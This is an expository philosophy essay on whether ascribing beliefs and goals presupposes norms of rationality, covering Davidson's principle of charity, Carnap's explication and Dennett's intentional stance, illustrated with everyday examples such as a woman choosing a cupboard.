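# Whether ascribing goals presupposes norms of rationality

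## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind and action disagree about whether ascribing goals presupposes norms of rationality. People explain and predict one another's behavior by citing what they want and believe, and they do the same with dogs, companies and machines. In the second half of the twentieth century, the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued that this practice assumes some degree of rationality. Davidson held, in *Problems in the Explanation of Action* (1987), that nothing counts as a belief or an intention unless it meets at least rough standards of consistency and correctness. Dennett held that crediting something with beliefs and desires means predicting it as one would predict a rational agent. If they are right, and if the standards in question are norms, then agency may lack an agreed exact definition of the kind physicists have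 for temperature, as knowledge and rationality do. Their opponents think that a creature's goals depend on its causes, history or make-up, and that a creature with goals is often rational but need not be.

### One act, many explanations

Ana opens the left of two kitchen cupboards because she wants tea and thinks it is there. Nearly anyone would explain her act this way, and the explanation works because the desire and the belief together show what she saw in favor of it. Davidson calls such a pair a "primary reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains.

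A quite different belief and desire would explain equally well why Ana opens the left-hand cupboard. In this case, she has given up tea and wants to keep it out of her sight. She needs a cup, both cupboards hold cups, and she thinks the tea is in the right-hand one, so she opens the left.

Let *p* be Ana's degree of belief that the tea is on the left, and 1 − *p* her degree of belief that it is on the right. Let *u* be the value she places on finding it: positive if she wants tea, negative if she is avoiding it. Opening the left cupboard is then worth *pu* to her and opening the right one (1 − *p*)*u*, so the left is the better choice whenever (2*p* − 1)*u* is greater than zero. This is true if she wants tea and thinks it is probably on the left, or if she is avoiding tea and thinks it is probably on the right. An observer who sees her choose therefore learns the sign of this product, but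 not the value of either factor. Davidson's *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980) describes the general problem as one in which two unknowns together produce a choice, and anyone who knew one could work out the other.

Even this calculation assumes that Ana takes the option that is better given what she believes and wants. Without that assumption, the excluded pairs become possible again. She might want tea, be sure it is on the right, and have a settled tendency to do whatever frustrates her own desires.

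Watching for longer helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose Ana takes down a tin of tea, boils water and drinks the result. Someone who insists that she wants to avoid tea can reply that she mistook the tin for coffee, and then that she thinks coffee tastes like this. Each addition fits her behaviour but makes the account of her sillier. Much of the dispute is about whether such an account breaches some norm or is just a bad hypothesis, of the kind a geologist would also reject. Asking Ana doesn't settle the matter either, because the listener has to work out what she means and whether she is sincere.

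### Ascription, attitudes, goals and agency

To ascribe an attitude to Ana is to say that she believes, wants or intends something. Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at how things are or might be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of two people with different attitudes to one proposition, one who hopes that snow is white and one who believes it. A goal is what someone wants or aims at, and the word covers desires, ends and any other state that favours an outcome.

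An agent is a system that acts from beliefs and goals. On Davidson's account, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If Ana wakes the cat by opening the cupboard, there is only one event, which is intentional under the description "opening the cupboard" and unintentional under "waking the cat". So anyone who calls something an agent has already ascribed attitudes to it, and any condition on ascribing attitudes is also a condition on agency.

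### The norms in question

A rationality norm is a standard for how attitudes ought to fit together or fit the evidence. Six of them do most of the work in the debate:

- Consistency. Ana should not believe both that the tea is in the left cupboard and that it is not.
- Believing what follows. If she believes that the tea and the sugar are on the left, she should believe that the tea is on the left.
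- Taking means to ends. If she intends to make tea and believes that this takes boiling water, she should intend to boil some.
- Transitive preference. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she should prefer tea to cocoa.
- Using all one's evidence. If she remembers putting the tea on the left but has since seen her flatmate move it, she should not go by the memory alone.
- Acting on one's overall judgement. If she thinks, all things considered, that tea at midnight is a bad idea, she should not make it.

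Coherence is the degree to which a set of attitudes or choices satisfies such norms. The norms concern how attitudes fit together, so none of them requires Ana to want tea. She can usually restore the fit either by boiling the water or by giving up on the tea. Davidson's *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985) argues that no factual belief is irrational on its own. A man who decides on thin evidence that his neighbour stole his rake may be wrong, but he is irrational only if the belief conflicts with something else he accepts, such as his own view of where the evidence points.

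In the same essay, Davidson warns about lists like the one above. He writes that there is no definite, short list of basic principles of rationality, and that nobody can settle in advance which departures an interpreter will be able to make sense of. His example of a disputed principle is that preferences should be transitive. Someone can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, since each step up adds only $200 to the rent, but she prefers the small to the large because the $400 difference outweighs the extra space. When told that her preferences are irrational, she answers that those are her critic's standards, not hers. She says she would take the large house if all three were on offer, and that she prefers the small to the large only when the medium is unavailable. Davidson admits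 that he might have trouble explaining what is wrong with this. He replies that he should never have tried to win her over to the principle, because everyone who has preferences already subscribes to it and she is breaking a rule of her own. Whether he can give that reply depends on the rest of his theory.

### Four things "normative concept" can mean

A descriptive concept sorts things by how they are, whereas a normative concept relates in some way to how they ought to be. That relation can take many forms. Arto Laitinen considers many possible senses of "normativity", including the requirements of rationality, the meaning of words and the authority of a person's own decisions. The question about agency requires distinguishing four senses.

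In the weakest sense, a concept is normative if the people who apply it follow norms in doing so. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature also follows norms, such as leaving the thermometer in long enough and not writing down a hoped-for number, but temperature is still a descriptive concept. Davidson conceded that investigators employ their norms whatever they study, but he made the stronger claim that in explaining an action they identify the attitudes themselves as answering to those norms. Anyone arguing from the weak sense to a strong one must also account for how many norms people use. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, cites work by philosophers and psychologists on the great variety of standards that govern everyday talk of belief. Curry argues that philosophers who tie belief to norms of interpretation must either stop calling belief constitutively normative or accept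 that the norms constituting it shift with context.

A concept may also be normative because applying it implies that something ought to be so. If Ana promised to bring the tea, for example, then other things being equal she ought to bring it. Perhaps "belief" is similar, and saying that Ana believes something implies that she ought to believe what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls such norms "engendered" by content, since the contentful state comes first and the ought follows from it. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), Papineau rejects the idea that belief is normative in this way. He accepts that there are sound prescriptions about what to believe, but thinks they come from general considerations such as moral or personal value, and that belief itself adds no further kind of prescription.

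Other norms make a thing what it is. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of ice hockey's ban on spearing an opponent with the stick, which it counts among the rules that constitute the game. On the parallel view of the mind, the norms come first, and a state is a belief with a particular content because those norms apply to it. The parallel is imperfect. A player who spears someone is still playing hockey, since a rule can apply even when people break it, whereas Davidson required attitudes to actually meet his standards to an adequate degree. Some critics discussed in the entry conclude that a principle of this kind is not a norm, because it determines what attitudes are but not how anyone should think.

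Finally, a concept can rest on an idealisation that happens to match a norm. Physicists reason about frictionless planes without suggesting that planes ought to be frictionless, and someone might likewise treat perfect coherence as a pattern that real minds approximate. *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* distinguishes a norm's scheme of categorisation from its "force-maker". A speed limit, for example, sorts cars into those above 50 and those below, and a law gives the sorting its force. A traffic engineer can use the same categories to model congestion without considering the law. The paper argues that, given this distinction, Davidson's theory is not normative, despite its reputation as a normative theory.

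### What an exact definition would have to do

Few everyday words have exact definitions that match every ordinary use, so lacking one would not set agency apart. A more reasonable test comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1945 used "explication" to name the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one, and who explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two stages. One first makes the old concept as clear as possible by informal means, with examples of what does and does not fall under it. Then one states explicit rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory that will use it.

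Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria, all matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in the contexts that matter, and it should be more exact. It should be fruitful, by which Carnap meant useful for stating many laws or generalisations. Finally, it should be simple, though simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that do well on the other three.

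His standard examples show how the criteria trade off. Biologists replaced the everyday concept *fish* with *piscis*, which Brun, simplifying, gives as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This excluded whales, which had counted as fish. The new concept was less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful, and fishmongers could keep using the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the change to *warm* in steps, from a quality ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number on a scale (temperature). A recent case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* is the astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet", which recognized eight planets and excluded Pluto.

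A concept has no single correct explication, though some serve a given purpose better than others. A definition of agency therefore does not fail merely because it excludes a few things that people call agents or counts a thermostat as one. But a definition can drift so far that it is no longer about agency. Peter Strawson made this objection to Carnap's whole method, arguing that to replace a puzzling everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical puzzles come from loose language, and that a puzzle which disappears under a more precise treatment was never a real one. Readers who side with Strawson will ask more of a definition of agency than readers who side with Carnap.

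### Three claims

The argument that agency belongs with knowledge and rationality consists of three claims:

1. The coherence claim: nobody can ascribe beliefs and goals to a system without assuming that its attitudes are largely coherent.
2. The norm claim: this requirement of coherence is a norm.
3. The indefinability claim: therefore agency resists exact definition, as knowledge and rationality have.

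One can accept or deny each of these claims separately. The coherence claim gives only a necessary condition. Even if we assume coherence, several interpretations can fit the same behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes. A philosopher who thinks that biology or wiring settles what Ana wants will deny the coherence claim, and may still find agency too vague to define.

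Others may accept that ascription requires coherence but deny that this requirement is a norm. Davidson observes in *What Thought Requires* (2001) that measuring length requires assuming that "longer than" is transitive, and that a single real exception would undermine the whole theory of length. Yet this assumption places no obligation on the objects measured. Davidson instead distinguished ascription from measurement on the grounds that people do not agree on all the standards of rationality, and that an interpreter can compare her standards with someone else's only by using her own.

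The step from norms to indefinability is also open to doubt, because norms can be exact. Speed limits are exact, and so are the axioms of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. Davidson himself counted decision theory and logic among the parts of rationality that one can state precisely. He concluded that nobody can reduce mental concepts to physical ones, but that is a separate question from whether anyone can define them exactly. He points out that a completed physics would not use the concept of sunburn, since a state of the skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Yet anyone can define sunburn in a line. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the norms of rationality are not codifiable, meaning that nobody could state them in full as a fixed set of principles. Davidson's remark that there is no list of basic principles suggests this but does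 not prove that nobody could write one.

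## Davidson on why attitudes require a rational pattern

Davidson defended the coherence claim for about thirty years, beginning with "Mental Events" (1970). He usually argued from how a person could come to understand a stranger to a conclusion about what it takes to have a mind. Some critics accept most of what he says about understanding a stranger but doubt that the conclusion follows.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

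Suppose an observer who knows no word of Ana's language sees her look out at the rain and utter a sentence. He could work out what the sentence means if he knew that she was voicing the belief that it is raining, or work out what she believes if he knew what the sentence means, but he knows neither. The cupboards example raised the same difficulty, because a belief and a desire jointly produced the choice. Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's description of a person's holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", what she believes and what she means.

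Davidson called the observer's task radical interpretation because the observer has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that assumes none of them. He adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. Davidson allowed richer evidence than Quine did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson's interpreter may know which sentences a speaker holds true. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but an observer can often tell that Ana accepts a sentence with no idea what it is about.

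To work out what Ana's sentences mean, the interpreter holds her beliefs fixed by assuming that what she believes about her immediate surroundings mostly matches what he believes. If she accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when the sky clears, he provisionally takes it to mean that it is raining. He then uses sentences like this to interpret others that are less closely tied to the surroundings, and keeps adjusting his guesses about beliefs and meanings to fit each other until neither needs further change.

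Sometimes the best adjustment is to conclude that the speaker is mistaken. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) describes a person who says "Lo, a rabbit" on seeing what the interpreter recognises as a hedgehog. The interpreter could decide that her word "rabbit" also covers hedgehogs. But if the usual translation has worked well on other occasions, and she could not see the animal's head from where she stood, it requires less revision to conclude that she made a mistake.

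In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson held that people engage in radical interpretation whenever they understand anyone, including speakers of their own language. He later gave up this view, as Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, and described the procedure as a conceptual exercise meant to show how someone could in principle work out another person's beliefs, desires and meanings all at once, and so how these depend on each other.

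### The principle of charity

The interpreter's opening assumption is part of what Davidson, again borrowing from Quine, called the principle of charity. He later divided it in two, and Ludwig keeps the parts separate because they rest on different grounds. The principle of correspondence has the interpreter take Ana's beliefs about her surroundings to be largely true, and the principle of coherence has him find her largely rational in what she believes and does. "Mental Events" combines the two in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, where Davidson asks for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards.

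Davidson thought that every interpreter must apply the principle of charity, because without it too many interpretations would fit the evidence. The sentence Ana utters when it rains could mean that it is raining, which she believes. It could mean that it is dry, which she believes even while watching water run down the window. Or it could mean that Peru is in Asia, which she believes only in wet weather. Each account fits her uttering the sentence when she does. If she may be wrong about nearly everything, reason badly and want anything at all, an interpreter can keep any of these accounts despite later evidence by changing what he says about her other beliefs, her desires or what her words mean. He would then have no grounds for choosing one account, and so no grounds for saying that she believes anything in particular.

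A critic may reply that the odd accounts, like the one on which Ana mistakes her tea for coffee, are just bad hypotheses. That seems right for the account involving Peru, which requires an unexplained link between the weather and Ana's beliefs about geography. It is less clear for an account that reverses everything, so that all her sentences mean the opposite of what they seem to mean, nearly all her beliefs are false, and she acts on them perversely. A single rule generates the entire reversal, so this account is not obviously more complicated than the usual one. The most obvious objection to it is that it makes Ana deeply irrational.

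Davidson concluded in 1973 that if we cannot interpret a creature as having largely consistent and largely true beliefs, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs or as saying anything. A year later, in "Psychology as Philosophy", he extended this to action, arguing that anyone who describes motions as behaviour, or credits someone with attitudes, is committed to finding a good deal of rationality in the pattern of behaviour and attitudes.

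How much charity this requires is open to dispute. On a strong reading, the interpreter should maximise agreement between himself and Ana. On a weaker reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Grandy, he should minimise only the errors he cannot explain. Suppose Ana's flatmate moved the tea while she was out. An interpreter who maximised agreement would have a reason to credit her with knowing where it is now. Grandy's interpreter puts himself in her place and attributes to her the false belief that anyone in her position would have. The weaker reading is much more plausible, and it still excludes a completely irrational creature.

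Davidson compared the different interpretations that charity still allows to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperatures.

### What makes a belief the belief it is

Besides the argument about evidence, Davidson had an argument about beliefs themselves, which does not need an interpreter. Ludwig illustrates it with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. Nobody would say a person believed this unless she also thought that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid, and that drawers open and have space inside them. Without such beliefs she would not have the concepts of a gun or a drawer, so whatever state she was in would not be that belief. In a 1982 essay included in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson likewise says that thinking a piece of ice is melting requires many true beliefs about ice, water and cold.

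Some of these connections are patterns of reasoning. Suppose we say that a man believes it is about to rain. He wants to stay dry, yet he has no tendency to pick up an umbrella or do anything else about it. He also thinks that whenever it rains it pours, but he doesn't expect it to pour. Davidson thought that the more such failures we add, the weaker the case for saying that he believes it is about to rain. Relations to other attitudes and to the world make a belief the belief it is, so it cannot in general lose them and stay the same belief.

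On this view, then, nobody could discover that creatures with attitudes are mostly rational in the way someone might discover that they are mostly right-handed, because anyone who has found beliefs and desires has already found the rational pattern. Davidson therefore rejected a proposal by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who wanted to explain an action by citing a law about what rational agents do and adding that this agent was rational. Davidson objected that the only way to establish that the agent was rational is to see whether the supposed law fits him, so citing his rationality explains nothing. He thought the explanation was instead the particular belief and desire that caused the act, out of the many that might have. He admitted that such explanations are "low-grade" compared with those of physics.

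These examples prove less than Davidson wanted. They show that a belief requires other beliefs, and that some of these must cohere. As Ludwig concedes, this alone does not rule out an agent who has many inconsistent beliefs and reasons badly most of the time. To argue that the pattern must be largely rational, Ludwig asks the reader to imagine an agent becoming gradually more incoherent, and to notice that it becomes less and less clear that there is still an agent. This is persuasive for extreme incoherence, but it does not establish where agency ends, and Ludwig agrees that the word "agent" is too vague to supply a cut-off.

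### How an agent can still be irrational

Davidson thought irrationality was real and common, although it may seem impossible if having attitudes requires a rational pattern. His test, as with the man who suspected his neighbour of stealing a rake, is whether a person fails by her own standards, not merely by a critic's.

Davidson illustrates the difference with a mistake of his own. He once walked into the wrong house in a row of attached ones. He was not surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, since she often visited. He was a little startled when she offered him a drink, and he assumed his own wife was responsible for the unfamiliar furniture. He realized where he was only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace were on the wrong sides. His belief that he was at home was false, but he had found a way to reconcile each new fact with it. He faulted himself for breaking a rule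 he accepted, that someone who has to keep inventing strange explanations should consider a different hypothesis.

A harder case is the person who knowingly acts against his own judgement. Davidson takes an example from Freud in which a man walking in a park moves a branch from the path into a hedge so that nobody will trip on it. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge and still be dangerous, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man thought, all things considered, that going back was not worth the time and trouble.

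Davidson holds that the man acted intentionally and had a reason, which was to remove a danger. He rejects the view of Plato's Socrates that nobody willingly does what he knows to be worse. He also rejects the view that an alien impulse overpowered the man, as Medea's passion for revenge overpowered her when she begged her own hand to spare her children. The man's wish to move the branch was one consideration in favour of going back, and he judged that other considerations outweighed it. But the wish also made him ignore his own principle of acting on his overall judgement, although it was no reason against that principle. Wishful thinking works in the same way. A young man's wish to have shapely calves causes him to believe that he has them, but it is no evidence for that belief.

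Irrationality of this kind involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes. Davidson noticed that such causes are common between people. In his example, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants his neighbour to come into his garden, and the neighbour, longing to see it, comes in. Davidson's wish caused the neighbour's longing without being a reason for it, and neither of them was irrational. He proposed that something similar can happen inside one person whose mind is partly divided. Each part contains beliefs, desires and principles that fit together fairly well, and an attitude in one part can cause a change in another without being a reason for it. The parts overlap, and Davidson denied that they are little agents. The division also allows a man to believe that he is bald and believe that he is not, if he keeps the two beliefs apart, although nobody can believe the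 open contradiction that he is both bald and not bald.

Davidson made only modest claims for this account, which does not explain why a mind divides or how one part prevails. Because he draws the boundaries where reasons stop operating normally, a breakdown of reason cannot also serve as independent evidence of a boundary. He also gave examples of mental causes that are not reasons but involve no irrationality, such as humming a tune to bring back a name.

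A more general worry is that, with enough divisions, an interpreter could turn any jumble of attitudes into a set of coherent parts, and the demand that the whole person be mostly coherent would lose its force. Davidson saw the tension between charity and the divided mind, and he called it a matter of degree. People can make sense of small lapses against a background they share with the person who lapses. As the lapses spread, it gets harder to say what any of her attitudes are, including the ones that were supposed to conflict. If Ana puts salt in her tea once, she has made a slip, but if nothing she does with tea, salt, cups or words connects with anything else, it is no longer clear that she has any view about tea that adding salt would conflict with.

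### What differs from physics

In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), Davidson asked whether the study of beliefs, desires and intentional action can be scientific. He thought psychologists already had good scientific theories of some mental phenomena. The nineteenth-century experimental psychologist Gustav Fechner had proposed that the felt intensity of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical magnitude, and Davidson considered this roughly correct. He was more impressed that listeners who hear two notes and tune a third to sound midway between them largely agree, and that their settings are consistent enough with one another to place felt pitch on a scale of equal intervals, without referring to vibrations per second.

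Davidson's test case for the attitudes was his own Unified Theory, which combines a theory of meaning with the mathematical theory of choice. He considered whether its holism, its reliance on the world outside the agent, or its norms might disqualify it.

Holism means that the theory assigns content to a belief or sentence only through its relations to others. Davidson answered that all measurement is like this. We can assign a weight to an object only by relating it to other objects, and those relations make a theory of weight possible. He replied similarly about thought's dependence on the outside world. What Ana's thoughts are about depends partly on her past dealings with tea, and a psychological theory cannot explain that history. This makes the theory less complete than physics, but volcanology and the theory of evolution have the same limitation.

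Norms of rationality shape both the formal theory and its application to an actual person. The theory describes someone with perfect logic, consistent preferences and beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Davidson saw no contrast with physics in the theory itself, because its axioms are as precise as any that physicists use. To apply the theory, an interpreter has to pair Ana's states with sentences of his own, and he picks the pairing that makes her most intelligible by his own standards of rationality. Davidson compared this to fitting a curve to a set of points, which physicists also do. But in psychology "there is a brain at each end", so the interpreter is making sense of someone who has standards of her own, unlike the objects a physicist studies.

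The interpreter also lacks a check that the physicist has. Two people who weigh a stone can agree beforehand on what the numbers mean, but an interpreter has to use his own standards even when comparing them with other people's.

Davidson concluded that a theory of this kind does not reduce to physics, because nobody can define its basic concepts in physical terms and no precise laws connect the two vocabularies. He left open whether it deserves to be called a science, and said that he did not much care. He acknowledged that the theory describes perfectly consistent agents, so it does not account for irrationality, and anyone applying it to real people has to add a great deal of charity. He also acknowledged that it is static, with no account of how people take in new information.

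On this view, attributing attitudes differs from physics because of what interpreters do. A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why facts about interpreters should settle anything about the people they interpret.

### From knowing a mind to having one

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore challenged Davidson's approach in "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?". One objection, which Fodor shared with the linguist Noam Chomsky, was that nobody learns a language this way, since linguists in the field have far more to go on than the radical interpreter does, and children are born with a good deal of grammar. Davidson replied in "Interpreting Radical Interpretation" (1994), and more briefly in the 1995 essay, that he had never meant to describe how anyone learns a language or to deny linguists any kind of evidence. He wanted to know what features of thought and speech make them intelligible to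 others. He wrote that even if everyone were born speaking Polish, it would still be a question how people understand each other.

That answers the objection about method, but it does not show that whatever is needed to know someone's attitudes is also needed to have them. To take a patient's pulse, a nurse may need him to keep still, but he has a pulse even if he fidgets. Likewise, an interpreter may have to assume that Ana is rational in order to find out what she believes, but she might have beliefs even if she were not rational.

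Ellis presses this objection using a view that Quine mocked as the "myth of a museum", on which beliefs and meanings are inner exhibits displayed to the mind. Someone who held this view could accept everything Davidson wrote about interpreters. She would say that interpreters have to assume agreement and consistency because they cannot see the exhibits, and that their theories, when they succeed, describe the exhibits correctly. Ellis thinks the museum view is confused, but the interpreter's predicament does not refute it.

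Ellis argues that Davidson needs a further premise: for every being that thinks, some possible interpreter who knew everything that being would do in any circumstances could find out what it believes. Given that premise, every mind has whatever an interpreter must find in a mind. But the fact that people understand each other is not enough to establish the premise. Similarly, some chairs are comfortable, and comfortable chairs feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that a chair must feel good to sit in.

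Several philosophers would reject the premise. Colin McGinn thinks a person could systematically refuse to let experience shape his beliefs, and that he would merely be uninterpretable. John Searle holds that conscious mental states could exist, with all their essential properties, in a creature that showed no behaviour at all. Davidson took the opposite view, writing in 1990 that "what we could not interpret is not thought". This is stronger than his 1973 claim, which was only that there would be no reason to count an uninterpretable creature as having beliefs.

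Davidson's main argument for the stronger claim, as Ludwig reconstructs it, is that language is public by nature, so all the evidence for what a speaker means must be available to any potential interpreter. One cannot ascribe attitudes without interpreting speech. The evidence for attitudes must therefore be public too, and public facts must settle what people think.

Both steps of the argument can be challenged. Communication requires that people can often understand each other, but Ludwig thinks it would be enough if speakers who believe similar things about their surroundings, and can say similar things about them, could interpret one another. Davidson needs anyone to be interpretable by any speaker in any environment, which the public character of language does not obviously guarantee. The step from speech to attitudes is even weaker, because it assumes that only creatures with a language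 can think. Most philosophers deny this, and a dog barking up the tree where a cat has gone seems to be a counterexample. Davidson argued for the assumption, but on Ludwig's reading his reasoning is circular, because it already assumes that something independent of a creature's thoughts fixes their content, which the argument from public language was supposed to show.

The circularity weakens the case for correspondence more than the case for coherence. Davidson had to appeal to an interpreter to show that a speaker's beliefs about the world must be mostly true. The examples of the gun, the ice and the umbrella, which are meant to support coherence, concern what it is to have a belief, so they would be no less convincing if there were no interpreters.

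Fodor and Lepore raise a different objection in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. They aim it at Dennett, but it applies to anyone who treats charity as part of the concept of belief. They suppose that beliefs are by definition mostly true and mostly rational, and then imagine "shmeliefs", states that do everything beliefs do and have the same kind of content, but that no definition guarantees to be mostly true or rational. If people turned out to have shmeliefs instead of beliefs, they would still have minds, and the definition would show only how we use the word "belief". To rule this out, a defender of charity has to show that no state could have content without meeting the standards of charity.

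That is hard to do for truth, but Davidson has more to say about coherence. Shmeliefs are supposed to play the same role as beliefs, and the role of the belief that it is about to rain includes leading people who want to stay dry to fetch their umbrellas. A state that plays this role already stands in some of the relations Davidson had in mind, whatever we call it.

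## Dennett's intentional stance and its assumption of rationality

Daniel Dennett also held that anyone who ascribes beliefs and goals must assume rationality, but he argued from prediction, whereas Davidson had argued from the interpretation of speech. Dennett's argument therefore applies to mice and machines as well as people. Critics can also test it by checking whether any particular prediction needed the assumption.

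### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could start from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and trace what happens inside it until it prints a move. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but the calculation is far too long, and people mostly use this stance to predict breakdowns, for example that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

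If she knows the program, she can instead follow its instructions and see what move they produce. This is the design stance, which ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. Almost everyone takes this stance towards an alarm clock, expecting it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The stance is reliable only while the clock works properly. Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers* that one has to go back to physics to predict what a clock will do when full of liquid helium.

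By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could still predict the computer's move from the intentional stance, by working out the best move given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the computer's information about the board, and expecting the computer to make it. This stance assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and that they designed it well. "Rational" here means only optimal relative to the system's goals, constraints and information, which may include misinformation. Such predictions are risky, because there may be no single best move, the player may be too weak to find it, or the program may have a flaw. But usually only a handful of the legal moves are worth considering, so even a player who cannot predict the exact move can rule out most of them.

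In 1971 Dennett called anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system, and he set aside the question of whether such systems really have beliefs. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that some computers are undeniably intentional systems in this sense, whether or not any computer can think. Ten years later Dennett made the much bolder claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

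### The strategy step by step

*True Believers* describes the strategy in steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and history. The main rule is to credit it with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For example, someone who has spent an hour in a room will know a good deal about it, but probably not the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers.

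Next she works out what the system ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. He then adds whatever they believe is good for them or is the best means to something else they want. Finally, she works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that the system will do it. If a mouse can see a cat by the hole on its left and cheese by the hole on its right, nearly anyone can predict that it will head for the cheese.

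False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. A man may falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he has the true beliefs that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool. Dennett guesses that the main rule covers more than nine tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubts that anyone could count them. On his account, the predictor also starts by assuming that the agent reasons perfectly, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, and she lowers her estimate when the agent falls short.

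This procedure offers a way around the problem of Ana's cupboards, where her choice revealed only the product of a belief and a desire. Dennett raises the same problem about a man who stands under a tree, apparently to keep dry, and answers that people's beliefs and desires must in general be the ones they ought to have in their circumstances. If Ana put the tea in the left-hand cupboard an hour ago, she ought to believe it is still there, so opening that cupboard suggests that she wants tea. This is only a default, and a special explanation could overturn it. The rule is also a better guide to beliefs than to tastes, since Ana's needs don't determine whether she ought to want tea or cocoa.

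### Two arguments for assuming rationality

Suppose we credit a mouse with two beliefs: that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We can predict that it will avoid the left only if we assume that it draws the conclusion that follows from them. Otherwise, Dennett argues, we cannot rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid", and ascribing the beliefs gives us no predictive power. On his view, the mouse need not recite the inference, which we can treat either as a rule the mouse follows or as a further belief.

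Dennett admits that no actual creature is perfectly rational. If a creature draws a certain inference about some subjects but not others, a predictor can list the subjects. But the more exceptions she finds, the more cumbersome her predictions become, until she stops using beliefs to predict behavior and turns to the design stance. Dennett and Stich later disagreed about how well the intentional stance copes with people who reason badly.

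Dennett opposed building a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. He imagines poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither side notices. They are playing chess and making mistakes, and it would be odd to say that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Similarly, a man who refuses to accept a consequence of what he has just said cannot defend himself by saying that he is allowed a certain number of lapses. This is Dennett's clearest reason for calling rationality a norm of belief rather than a trait that most believers happen to have.

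His other argument appeals to evolution. He imagines explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay, but are otherwise unlike human beings. If natural selection has been at work, the explorers can expect these creatures to respond appropriately to at least some common events around them. Once the explorers know the local dangers and resources, they can work out which goals and information would serve the creatures best, and ascribe desires and beliefs accordingly.

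Dennett adds that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it were a capacity to believe truths. He calls this wording eccentric because it suggests that a species might try out a faculty for mostly false beliefs and then lose it. In his view, no such faculty would deserve to be called a belief system. Dennett is thus making one claim about what selection produces and another about what counts as belief, and the two need different support.

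### Patterns that are real but visible only from a stance

Robert Nozick objected that if having beliefs is a matter of being predictable in a certain way, whether someone has them might depend on who is doing the predicting. He imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs. To them, people would be like thermostats. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials, but they do not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

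He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human who both watch a woman answer the telephone. She says the caller is coming home early, asks whether he is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Without the concepts of belief and desire, he would find his rival's success miraculous.

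Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains exactly what the Martians miss. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the rule takes far fewer. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett calls a series random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. A pattern is real if some shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the pattern is still real, because stating the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter than giving the full list, until the exceptions become too numerous.

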